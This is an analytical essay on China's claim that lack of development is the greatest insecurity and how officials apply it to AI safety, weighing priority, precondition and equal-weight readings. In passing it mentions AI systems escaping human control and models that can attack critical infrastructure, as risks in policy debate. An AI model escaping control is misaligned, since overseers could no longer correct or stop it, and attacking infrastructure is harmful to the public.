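# China's argument that lack of development is the greatest insecurity, applied to AI

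## Where the idea that development is security comes from

Chinese officials have argued for more than a decade that development is the foundation of security, because a country that stays poor or technologically weak cannot protect itself or keep order at home. The bluntest version of the argument is that "lack of development is the greatest insecurity". Officials first applied this reasoning to trade, infrastructure and poverty, and now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Many proposals for making AI safe would slow or restrict the most powerful systems. But if lack of development is itself a danger, then safety also depends on having access to AI and being able to build and run it.

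### Terms

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, or freedom from accidents, and security, or protection from threats. Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a study of how Chinese experts and officials approach catastrophic risks from AI, noted that only context shows which meaning a speaker intends, and that the ambiguity often blurs discussion of extreme risks. A minister who calls development the foundation of *anquan* may be thinking of foreign pressure or unrest, while an engineer who works on the *anquan* of an AI system may be thinking of malfunctions. A claim about a country's security can therefore be mistaken for a claim about an AI system's safety, which needs its own evidence. The Chinese texts from before the AI debate mostly concern security.

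In Chinese official usage, "development" means economic and technological growth. For AI, it means building, spreading and using AI systems. Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is one way some researchers expect AI to cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting damage to civilisation.

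### The 2014 Shanghai speech

The best-known statement of the idea comes from a speech President Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai on 21 May 2014, at a summit of the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia (CICA), a regional security forum. In the Foreign Ministry's English text, *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation* (Xi, 2014), he said that development "means the greatest security" for most Asian countries and called it the "master key" to the region's security problems.

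Xi's line about the greatest security comes from a passage proposing a concept of security that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. He brought in development to explain "sustainable", arguing that security lasts only if states also attend to development. Before the line itself, he called development the foundation of security and security the precondition for development, and said that peace does not grow on barren land and development does not bear fruit in wartime.

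The Chinese version of Xi (2014), *积极树立亚洲安全观 共创安全合作新局面*, starts the passage with a firmer phrase than the English. Where the English has a need to "focus on both development and security", the Chinese has 发展和安全并重, which means giving the two equal weight. Within a few lines, Xi also made each depend on the other and called development the greatest security. Equal weight leaves open which should yield when the two conflict, while "greatest" suggests that development comes first. The passage is most consistent if read as a claim about means: where poverty is the main source of trouble, growth does more for security than anything else a government can do. Xi also limited the claim to "most" Asian countries, a qualification that others tend to drop when they repeat the line.

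The speech had a diplomatic purpose too. Several of China's neighbours were in dispute with it over islands and sea borders. Jamestown Foundation's *Development is the Key to Peace* read the speech as a rejection of the premises of those disputes: if Asian states care about development above all, territorial conflict matters less than trade and integration, where China's rise clearly benefits the region. A Japanese analysis in the AJISS-Commentary series identified the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as the institutional side of the same idea. Xi had first proposed the bank to Indonesia's parliament in October 2013, and in Shanghai he called for its early launch. By claiming that development is security, he moved the conversation from territory, where neighbours feared China, to investment, where they wanted its money. That motive does not make the claim false, but it helps explain why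 Chinese diplomats took it into other fields.

China applied this idea to digital technology in a statement to the United Nations working group on the security of information and communications technology. The statement, apparently from 2019, is held in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database. It urged states to hold on to "the master key of development" in dealing with security challenges, and to narrow the digital gap between rich and poor countries. Like Xi, the delegation called for equal attention to security and development. It also complained that some states use "national security concerns" as a pretext for holding back the technical progress of others. This complaint, which does not appear in the Shanghai passage on development, turned the idea into an objection to restrictions on technology.

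Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, broadened the idea at a meeting on conflict and fragile states. Xinhua's *Development holds key to unraveling global security crisis* reported that he asked the international community to look at security through "the lens of development" at every stage of peacemaking and peacekeeping. He also demanded that outsiders attach no political conditions to aid, trade or security cooperation.

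### Coordinating development and security

Inside China the idea has a different history, and the shift there was mostly from development toward security. The Communist Party's standing formula is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which some translators render as "integrating" the two. Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* introduces the chapter on this formula in a 150-page manual that the Party distributed to its committees in early 2022. According to the Center's editors, the Party for decades judged local officials largely by the economic growth of the places they ran, and officials worked under the slogan that development was the solution to all problems. By the time Xi took power, the security services were worried about corruption, foreign espionage and the political effects of the internet, while economists were worried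 about pollution, inequality and dependence on construction and exports.

New roads and railways bring smaller returns once a country already has many, and rising wages were pricing Chinese goods out of some export markets.

The Party's propaganda department and the office of its National Security Commission compiled the manual as an answer to both groups. They compared development and security to two wings or two wheels, and told officials that raising living standards "is not everything" in winning public support. They also said that using development to advance security was no longer enough, and that officials now had to use security to protect development. Much of the chapter concerns self-reliance, because foreign suppliers could cut Chinese firms off from technology they need.

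Xi had used the formula in 2014, but it took some years to enter economic planning. Jie Dalei, in *理论视野下的安全与发展* ("Security and Development in Theoretical Perspective"), names 29 October 2020 as the turning point. On that day a Party plenum adopted proposals for the next five-year plan that raised the formula to a guiding idea for the economy. (The Center for Strategic Translation puts the plenum in 2021.)

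The formula's wording is stable, but officials assign development and security different roles within it. In 2014 Xi made development the foundation and security the condition. Fu Mengzi, vice president of a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, wrote in 2022 that development is the premise and security the guarantee, and that without security development comes to nothing; the essay is available in English as CSIS's *Global Security Initiative*. Chen (2026), the minister of state security, reversed these roles in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, calling security the precondition and development the guarantee. He also extended Deng Xiaoping's maxim that development is the "hard truth" (硬道理), crediting Xi with the view that security is a hard truth as well. Because officials can stress either development or security and stay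 within doctrine, a quotation stressing one is poor evidence of how the Party would decide a conflict between them.

The Chinese government's fullest public account of its security policy is the State Council Information Office's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) ("China's National Security in the New Era"), published on 12 May 2025. One of its six chapters is about strengthening security through development and pursuing development under secure conditions, and it aims for a "dynamic balance" between the two. Yet the preface opens by stating that security is the most important thing for a country, according to the rough translation in Erickson's *New White Paper* (2025). The white paper also puts political security, which in practice means above all the Party's hold on power, first among the kinds of security. It describes the security China seeks as relative, something to adjust as the economy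 and society change, and it opposes the "generalization of security", much the same complaint that Chinese diplomats had made at the UN. It mentions AI briefly, among technologies that bring both new abilities and unpredictable risks.

### When the two aims conflict

Jie, who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues that nobody would need to coordinate development and security if they always strengthened each other. This point is missing from the metaphor of wings and wheels. He describes three possible relations between development and security.

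The familiar view is that development and security reinforce each other. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer has argued that wealth is a form of latent power, and a state without it has little to defend itself with. Development also depends on security, for which Jie cites Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where economic life is impossible because nobody is secure.

Development and security can also compete for limited resources. Jie applies the economic idea of diminishing marginal returns, which means that the more a state has already spent on one aim, the less it gains from each further unit of spending. A state that has put nearly everything into one aim would therefore gain by moving some resources to the other. The classic example is the choice between guns and butter, or military and civilian spending, and Jie points to the Soviet Union, whose heavy emphasis on military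 industry caused it serious trouble in the long run. The trade-off between resilience and efficiency is less obvious. Spare capacity and domestic suppliers make an economy less vulnerable to outside pressure, but they cost more than specialisation and trade.

Development can also undermine security, though this happens only over time and between states. When a country grows strong, others may feel threatened and try to restrict its growth, fairly or not. International relations theory calls this the security dilemma, in which a country's pursuit of security can damage its own development. The growing country's idea of security may also expand. Jie gives the example of the United States, where John Quincy Adams wanted to stay out of foreign quarrels in 1821, Franklin Roosevelt's government wanted a friendly international environment by the 1940s, and George W. Bush set out to end tyranny in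 the world in 2005. Each step raised the standard for feeling secure, so the country could feel less secure even as it grew stronger. Jie sees a milder change in Chinese official language, from making good use of a favourable period in 2006 to "shaping" national security in 2020.

This last relation is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that development is the greatest security. Xi's 2014 sentence was about countries that are insecure because they are poor, while Jie describes how further development can bring new rivals and larger ambitions to countries that succeed. Jie regards the balance as a difficult problem that China has yet to solve, but he does not conclude that China should grow more slowly.

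### The negative form, and an economist's warning

"Lack of development is the greatest insecurity" is harder to trace than Xi's positive version. Web searches for the Chinese wording, 不发展是最大的不安全, and close variants have not found it in any official text or shown who said it first. An official may still have used it in a speech or briefing that is not online.

The nearest wording comes from Zhang Ming, an economist and deputy head of the finance and banking institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. In his closing speech to the annual meeting of the China Society of World Economics, he said that development is the greatest security for a large developing country like China, and that "without development, there can be no security". The speech appeared in English in November 2024, and Pearls and Irritations republished it as *Deputy Director of CASS Institute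 of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*.

Zhang criticised excessive concern with security within China, which he called the trap of "pan-securitization". He suggested that whenever China concentrates on growth, Washington might stir up geopolitical tension to draw China's attention back to security, and he compared this with the effect of the American "Star Wars" missile-defence programme on the Soviet Union. He presented this as a possibility to guard against and gave no evidence that any American government had adopted such a plan. His practical advice does not depend on the United States having one. He recommended more flexible diplomacy, more room for private firms in services, transfers to poorer households and a single national market. Chinese diplomats had accused foreign governments of inflating security concerns, and Zhang made the same criticism of his own country's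 policy. He did so in approved language, ending with the official call for a positive interaction between high-quality development and high-level security. He was prominent enough to have attended a symposium on the economy under Premier Li Qiang that October.

Zhang's sentence and the negative slogan differ logically. Saying that there is no security without development makes development a necessary condition for security, and a country can accept that while believing that war or a technological accident is a greater danger. Saying that lack of development is the *greatest* insecurity ranks it above every other threat. Justifying that ranking requires comparing the dangers, which neither Xi nor Zhang did.

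The same tension between growth and control has shaped Chinese AI policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides that policy into a permissive period from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, a looser phase until early 2025 that was meant to revive growth, and a fourth, unsettled period that began with the success of the AI company DeepSeek.

### Evidence from poverty and conflict

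The general claim has support outside China. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) makes a similar case, with figures, in *The Security Dividend of Development* (2025). More than a billion people live in acute multidimensional poverty, which is measured by deprivations in health, schooling and living standards. Nearly half of them live in places affected by conflict or fragility. UNDP also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that a dollar spent on prevention can save up to $103 in conflict costs. UNDP's *Development financing is an investment in collective security* (2026) again asked governments to put development at the centre of security debates. Weeks later, though, its *Uniting Security and Human Development in an Age of Fracture* (2026) described security and development interests as diverging.

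These figures show that poverty and conflict often occur together, but not that poverty is the cause. UNDP describes a cycle in which war ruins economies and the resulting destitution often feeds more war. Its most striking example is of conflict leading to poverty. In Yangon, Myanmar's largest city, urban poverty rose from 10% to 43% in a few years. Weak or predatory government could also cause both. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to find cases in which incomes changed for some outside reason, such as a drought or a swing in export prices, and check whether violence followed. UNDP's project figures, such as the 80,000 women entrepreneurs it has supported in Afghanistan, are counts of the people a programme reached, with no comparison group to show how much violence it prevented. The IMF estimate is an upper figure, and it concerns prevention, which is narrower than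 economic growth.

A proven causal link between development and security would support Xi's claim about poor countries, where jobs, electricity and working public services may well reduce the risk of violence. But it would not show how much security a middle-income or rich country gains from further growth, and it would reveal little about the dangers a new technology creates as it spreads.

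## What the claim means when officials apply it to AI

The negative form of the slogan, 不发展是最大的不安全, appears word for word in the white paper on national security that China's State Council Information Office published in May 2025. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) translated it as "the failure to develop is the greatest insecurity". The sentence is about development in general and follows a reminder that high-quality development is the country's first task. On AI, the white paper instead calls for China to build its system for supervising and assessing AI on the principle of equal weight for development and security (发展与安全并重). Web searches have found no official statement about AI that contains the slogan.

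The drafters' explanation of the slogan is more modest than the slogan. They wrote that if development and reform stall, security becomes hard to achieve and its foundations weaken. Like the economist Zhang Ming's version, this makes development necessary for security without ranking its absence above other dangers. In the next paragraph they added that high-quality development is also impossible without high-level security. Elsewhere they conceded that a country has no fewer problems after it develops than before. The slogan's term 不发展 literally means "not developing". A country that delays one type of AI system by a year is still developing, so someone who accepts the slogan can also accept the delay.

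### Three claims and how to tell them apart

An official who links development with safety in AI could be making any of three claims. The priority claim is that development outranks safety when the two conflict. The precondition claim is that safety is impossible without development. The equal-weight claim is that the two must advance together and neither outranks the other.

The priority and equal-weight claims are about how to choose, while the precondition claim is about how the world works and does not refer to conflict. The sentences in this table are illustrations, not quotations, and each would show fairly clearly whether a speaker holds the claim.

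| Claim | A sentence that would confirm it | A sentence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | "If a safety rule slows the building of AI, the rule must give way." | "We will stop any AI system that people cannot reliably control, whatever the economic cost." |
| Precondition | "A country with no AI skills, computing power or systems cannot keep itself safe from AI." | "A country can keep itself safe from AI without building or using any." |
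| Equal weight | "Neither aim has a standing right to win, so we settle each conflict on its merits." | "When the two conflict, the same one always wins." |

These sentences test what a speaker believes, not whether the belief is true. A country that stayed safe with almost no AI of its own, perhaps through import rules and help from its neighbours, would be a real-world counterexample to the precondition claim.

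The precondition claim does not entail the priority claim, because something can be necessary for safety and still need limits. Radiotherapy requires radiation, for example, but doctors limit the dose because too much kills. Under the precondition claim, a country is safe only if its AI development reaches some minimum level. The claim leaves open whether there is also a maximum safe level, which would depend on how good the available safeguards are. A government that believed in both limits would promote AI below the minimum and restrict it above the maximum, without contradicting itself.

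The claim that a country needs some development to be secure justifies putting development ahead of restrictions on AI only with a further premise. Either more development always makes the country safer, or the country is still so far below the minimum it needs that every restriction makes it less safe overall. The second could be true of a country with few engineers and nobody to inspect the AI systems it imports. It is much harder to defend for a country whose companies build some of the most capable systems in the world. Treating development as a single quantity also hides differences between kinds of development. A country may need more people who can test AI systems without needing a more powerful system to test.

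None of the dated statements below contains the priority claim. Officials most often treat safety as a limit on AI development or as something development needs, and only some make the precondition claim.

### Safety as a limit, and as a set of brakes

At a Security Council briefing on AI in July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that may have serious negative consequences. This request covers building as well as use, so it implies that safety can rule out some development, which counts against the claim that development takes priority.

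Near the end of the speech, however, Zhang said that China would "continue to prioritize development". He had just named Xi's three global initiatives, on development, security and civilisation, and was giving each a phrase in turn: prioritise development, maintain common security, promote exchanges between cultures. Although the first phrase sounds like the priority claim when quoted alone, he did not say that development should take precedence if it conflicts with safety. He presented poorer countries' access to AI as a matter of fairness and did not argue that unequal access makes the world less safe.

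At his annual press conference on 7 March 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said of AI that one should check the brakes before setting off. He named safety as one of three things to ensure, along with fairness and the use of AI for good, according to *AI Safety in China #12*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Under safety he included human control, risk assessment, and making AI systems easier to interpret and predict. His metaphor puts a safety check before development, the reverse of "develop first", but it doesn't cover when to slow down or stop once under way.

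At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science and technology, said that a driver on a highway who cannot rely on the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that he used this comparison to reject the idea that development and safety contradict each other. On this view, development depends on safety, and a good reason to invest in safety is that it lets a country develop faster. This is a strong argument for safety measures that speed up development, such as tests that make customers trust a product, but it doesn't support measures that only slow development down.

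Ding went further on competition between countries, calling disorderly competition in AI a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect, and saying that China would not take part in reckless competition. Concordia AI notes that senior officials rarely apply the term to specific risks, and that when they applied it to finance, the government tended to take concrete action as well. A government that always put development first would have little reason to promise restraint in a race, but China did not give up much by making this promise in Davos while Washington was restricting chip exports to it.

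Within China, Chen Changsheng, who helped draft the government's annual work report, told reporters in March 2025 that AI development should go ahead "under the premise of ensuring safety". The work report did not mention AI safety.

### Development as a condition of security

The clearest claim that development is a precondition for security comes from Fu Cong, Zhang's successor at the UN, in a Security Council debate on science in October 2024. He called narrowing the digital divide "a necessity to address security risks" as well as a requirement of development (Fu 2024, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). He reasoned that developing countries, long excluded from technical progress, can easily become "weak links in global security". The dangers he had in mind were mostly what English speakers call security risks: terrorist recruitment online, disinformation,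 cyberattacks and military uses of AI.

Fu immediately added that safety and control are the bottom-line requirement for developing technology, and that people must keep AI under their control at all times. So although Fu made the precondition claim most plainly of the officials, he did not infer the priority claim from it.

Fu did, however, rank two dangers. After criticising countries that use national security as an excuse to hold back other countries' high-tech firms, he said he was worried that such man-made divisions would do more harm to international peace than the risks of the technology itself. None of these officials came closer to saying that lack of development is the greatest insecurity. But the greater danger in Fu's comparison is a world that foreign restrictions have split into hostile camps, which is different from a lack of development. He cited the UN secretary-general's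 warning about a world of two markets and two sets of rules, but did not estimate either danger. Wang had made a milder version of the argument in March, when he said American technology restrictions would weaken humanity's ability to deal with risks.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin also treats AI development as a condition of security, but he means the security of the Chinese state. He set out his views in two essays for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, in the April 2025 essay he accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking latecomers in AI. He also warned that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation and the balance of world power, and called for stronger risk assessment to keep technology safe, reliable and controllable.

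Chen's 2026 essay is more combative. He wrote that technological competition between the great powers had reached the stage of close-quarters combat, and pointed to the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He listed six struggles for the security services and others to wage, against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockade. He placed AI research, industry and applications under the struggle against blockade, which he said is meant to solve the problem of technologies that China cannot get by asking, buying or begging.

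That is a precondition claim about security from other states: China must develop AI because otherwise a rival could cut it off. The claim does not depend on whether AI systems malfunction. But in the same sentence of the essay, Chen also called for assessing and preventing the latent risks of frontier technologies and guarding Chinese technology against foreign theft. Chen did not say what should happen if the assessment found that a system useful against a blockade was dangerous.

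An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, comes closer to applying the slogan to AI. The head of an office at its national security research centre published it in December 2024. His list of AI risks includes deepfakes, cyberattacks, systems that nobody can explain, and developing more slowly than other countries. He therefore treats a lack of AI development as a form of insecurity, but does not claim that it is the greatest. Concordia AI reports that he also rejects developing first and governing later.

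### "Priority" and "balance"

Chinese officials sometimes call AI development a priority. Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, told a conference in November 2025 that the country would continue to prioritise AI development in its 2026–30 plan (Li 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). In a 2026 *Qiushi* article, Yu Xiaohui, president of a state research academy for information technology, relayed Xi's view that speeding up the development of AI is a strategic question for China.

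Giving AI this kind of priority in a plan means allocating money, staff and official attention to it ahead of other industries or lines of research. A government can fund AI research first and still forbid companies to release a system that fails a safety test. To confirm the priority claim, Wu would have had to say that development should override the test.

When Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that how to find a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the ..." (Bailey and Lin, 2025, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*). This is hard to reconcile with Ding's remarks in Davos six months earlier. By Jie Dalei's reasoning about coordination, Li was admitting that development and security can conflict, and he added that people have not agreed how to settle the conflict.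 His remark is therefore an unusually candid equal-weight statement.

In the same speech, Li named a shortage of chips and computing power as a bottleneck for AI, and warned that monopolies and blockades would leave the technology to a few countries and companies. In AFP's account, he treated access as a question of who benefits from AI and did not make it a condition of safety. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu criticised "unilateralism and protectionism" at a later meeting.

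By then, China's formal position already gave development and security equal weight. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in October 2023, asks all countries to uphold that principle and makes protecting society's security a premise of AI development. The principle fits the view of Rebecca Arcesati, who follows Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) and has described the two aims as "at once reinforcing and competing" in Chinese debates about AI (in Arcesati and Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*).

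### Xi's keynote of July 2026

Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) contains four "observations" about AI, on innovation and development, security and control, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. On security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he added that governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

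In Shanghai in 2014, Xi called development the greatest security for most Asian countries. He made no similar claim about AI in 2026. The closest he came was to hope that AI would be an important driver of shared prosperity and common security, which is weaker than calling it necessary for security. Fu had argued for capacity-building in poorer countries on security grounds, but Xi placed it under global governance, as a way to close the AI divide and prevent a new "historical injustice". He did not base his promises of 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries on any argument about safety from AI.

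The speech's wording gives development and security equal weight but sets a fixed limit, which is human control. Xi compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop with both speed and stability, whereas Zhang, at the Security Council, had feared a runaway wild horse. The word "always" in the passage on human control leaves no exception for economically useful systems. Immediately after that passage, Xi asked countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He wanted strong controls on AI systems but objected to controls that some countries impose on others.

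*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits the line about preventing loss of control. It keeps the demand for permanent human control, so the ministry may have cut the line only for length. Still, anyone relying on the summary would miss the words that most interested foreign specialists.

Arcesati was one of them. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short commentaries from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, she called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. At a Politburo study session in January, he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. She also thought his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" could signal concern about safety flaws in the design of AI models or about systems that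 behave unpredictably.

Arcesati did not think the speech made clear that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. "Controllable" has long been a standard word in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. An essay published the day before in the Party's top theory journal had leaned toward a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. The press also reported possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese open-source models, which could come from fear of AI or simply from fear of losing valuable know-how. Arcesati suggested watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter official control of the industry.

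Xiaomeng Lu, who directs technology work at the consultancy Eurasia Group, attributed the change in tone to the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged, she wrote in the DigiChina collection, decision makers saw the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) as a distant problem and thought it was enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she argued, China has to engage with other countries' worries if it wants to lead. As evidence, she cited the prominent place of "inherent and secondary" risks in the speech, where leaders used to leave safety to the end or fold it into a list. She also cited Xi's fuller treatment of AI safety at a science conference a few days earlier.

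Lu's account fits the earlier swings between loose and strict AI policy in China, which *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) links to the leadership's changing view of China's relative strength. But the diplomats' language does not follow the same timetable. Zhang was already asking for a stop button in July 2023, when Chinese models were further behind. The main changes in 2026 were the speaker's rank and how much he said about the subject, so Lu's explanation works better for the top leadership than for the government as a whole.

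AI systems everywhere also became more capable and more worrying over the same period. That alone could have made Xi more concerned, even if Chinese models had stayed well behind. These explanations could be told apart only if AI kept advancing while China's relative position did not, for example if Chinese models fell behind and Xi kept up his warnings.

If Lu is right, her account supports the precondition claim only weakly. It would mean that Chinese leaders began to take the safety of powerful models seriously once China could build them, because they then had a reputation to protect and foreign markets to win. That would explain their motive, but it would not show that a country must build frontier AI to understand its dangers. It would also mean, uncomfortably, that the concern came after the capability. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic and whether action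 would follow. When she wrote, China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models.

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted more testing of AI systems before release and stricter rules on what companies may release, even though Xi had renewed his support for open-source AI.

### Sun Xiaobo and the reversed dependence

On 21 August 2026, five weeks after Xi's speech, Sun, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, spoke at a UN-linked meeting in Xi'an. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), he repeated the comparison of development and security to the two wings of a bird and said that China always puts equal emphasis on them. Between those two standard phrases, he made a stronger claim: "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development."

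That reverses the precondition claim, which says that a country without development has no security. Sun's claim is that a country without security has no development. Either claim can be true without the other. If both are true, a country has either both development and security or neither, which is roughly what the two wings are meant to convey. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* reads Xi's whole framework this way, as one in which development and security constitute each other.

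So Sun did not contradict Fu, who had said that poorer countries need technology to be secure. He did contradict the priority claim, at least in the long run, because if development cannot continue without security, a government that gives up security for more development eventually loses both. But his sentence does not put safety first either, for the same reason that the precondition claim does not put development first. Even if security is necessary for development, more of it, such as another year of testing, can at some point do more harm than good.

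Xi in 2014 and the 2025 white paper had both made the same claim about development in general, and Sun applied it directly to AI. His surrounding remarks show that by insecurity he meant the dangers of AI systems as well as threats from other states. He mentioned widespread worry about AI safety that year, including reports that some models can attack critical infrastructure, and asked countries to work together against abuse and malicious use.

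The sentence is false if taken literally, because AI has developed very quickly although nobody has been able to guarantee that it is safe. A more reasonable reading is that development will not last if people cannot rely on the technology, because a serious accident or attack could destroy public trust and lead to harsh restrictions. How strong the claim is then depends on what counts as a guarantee. Sun pointed to China's interim rules for generative AI services, its AI Safety Governance Framework and its work on new AI laws. He did not name a test that an AI system must pass or a result that would stop its release.

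## The argument that a country needs AI capability to be safe from AI

When Fu Cong warned that countries shut out of technical progress could become weak links in global security, he did not spell out why a country would need AI of its own to protect itself from AI. The fullest version of that argument has four steps:

1. AI risks reach every country, including those that build no AI.
2. Detecting, evaluating and countering these risks takes skilled people, computing power and access to AI models.
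3. A country that depends on foreign suppliers for these things is vulnerable, because the suppliers can withhold them.
4. A country without AI capability therefore cannot be safe from AI.

Web searches found no Chinese official who makes all four points together. Fu assumes, in the remark about weak links, that the risks reach poor countries. The clearest Chinese statement about skills and access comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of research institutions. In its founding document, CnAISDA urges the leading AI countries to help developing ones govern AI by working with them on infrastructure, safety-testing platforms and policy exchanges. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints the document.

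Officials often warn about foreign suppliers, as the Party manual and Chen Yixin's essays did, but they usually mean suppliers of industrial technology. Applying the warning to safety testing is a reconstruction, as is the conclusion, which goes further than Fu did.

"Capability" in that conclusion could mean three things. A country may be able to use AI, as when a hospital runs software that reads X-rays. It may be able to build frontier AI, which takes enormous computing power and highly sought-after engineers. Or it may have safety capacity, meaning people who can test a model, monitor it in use, respond when it causes harm and enforce rules on its supplier. A country can have plenty of one and little of another. The points about risks, skills and suppliers are all reasons to want safety capacity, but they are reasons to build frontier AI only if a country cannot get safety capacity any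 other way.

### How far the risks travel

The claim that AI risks reach every country is most plausible for the most severe risks. Singer and colleagues mention that AI could harm the whole world by helping people develop dangerous pathogens or by escaping human control. A pandemic would also reach countries that had no AI industry, and malicious software already crosses borders.

Other harms depend on how much AI a country uses. Faulty software for deciding welfare claims hurts people only where an agency has installed it, and attackers have less to aim at in a country with few connected systems. A programme that spreads AI through hospitals, banks and power grids therefore increases some of the dangers a country faces, which is a good reason for it to teach testing and emergency response alongside applications.

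The argument is weaker for the worst risks. If a laboratory abroad loses control of a powerful system, a ministry in Lusaka that knows how to test chatbots can do very little about it. Zambia's safety would depend on the precautions the laboratory takes and on the government that regulates it. So the case for regulating the companies that create a risk, wherever they are, gets stronger the further the risk can spread. Local capability helps more with harms that local authorities can reduce themselves, such as fraud with cloned voices, attacks on hospital computers or defects in imported products.

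### What an evaluator needs

The British government set up its AI safety institute, now the AI Security Institute, with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. The staff test models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and study how a developer could make a structured case that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Many poor countries can't afford that budget, but large AI companies spend many times as much on computing power alone.

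Britain is an imperfect test of whether a country needs its own frontier AI companies to evaluate AI, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Singapore and Kenya are better tests, since neither has a frontier AI company. Both were among the ten initial members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China was not a member, although its companies were building much stronger models than any in Singapore or Kenya.

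Singapore has also worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. In 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 experts, some of them from China, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. These examples show that a country can take part in testing and help set the research agenda without building a frontier model. It is less clear whether Singapore could examine the world's strongest models without help, since it did its red-teaming jointly with BAAI. Kenya's membership of the network is even weaker evidence, because a country can join without having tested anything.

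Evaluators can often hire or train the staff they need but may find it harder to get access to the models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and test it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and CnAISDA's main public advocate, makes the related argument that although open-source models may be easier to misuse, their transparency makes problems easier to detect.

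Outsiders usually see only the version of a closed model that the company sells. To test the model before release or without its safeguards, they need the company's consent or a law that compels access. The British and American institutes have tested models from companies located in their own countries, where governments have more leverage. A country with no such companies has less leverage. This is the best argument that safety capacity depends in some way on building AI.

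Still, a government can get access in other ways. It could run tests jointly with an institute in the developer's country, or make testing a condition of selling to its public services. Small countries would have more bargaining power as a group. An evaluator needs considerable ability to use AI, because its staff must run models and write tests for them. It also needs some understanding of how developers train models, but it does not need to train a frontier model itself.

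### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Recent events support the worry about suppliers. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which stops organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the listing still allows non-commercial contact, but that the boundary is unclear for AI, so people are likely to stay away. BAAI tests models for safety as well as developing AI, so the listing could harm its safety work, even though such listings are normally based on ties to a foreign military.

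Countries can also lose foreign help with safety because of politics in the donor country. The United States had promised $11 million to the international network of institutes, including $3.8 million through its aid agency, which the Trump administration then largely dismantled.

But some foreign tools are riskier to depend on than others. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI published an assessment of the frontier risks of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the British institute. A supplier cannot easily take back software that already runs on someone else's machines, but a company can cut off cloud computing or access to a closed model overnight.

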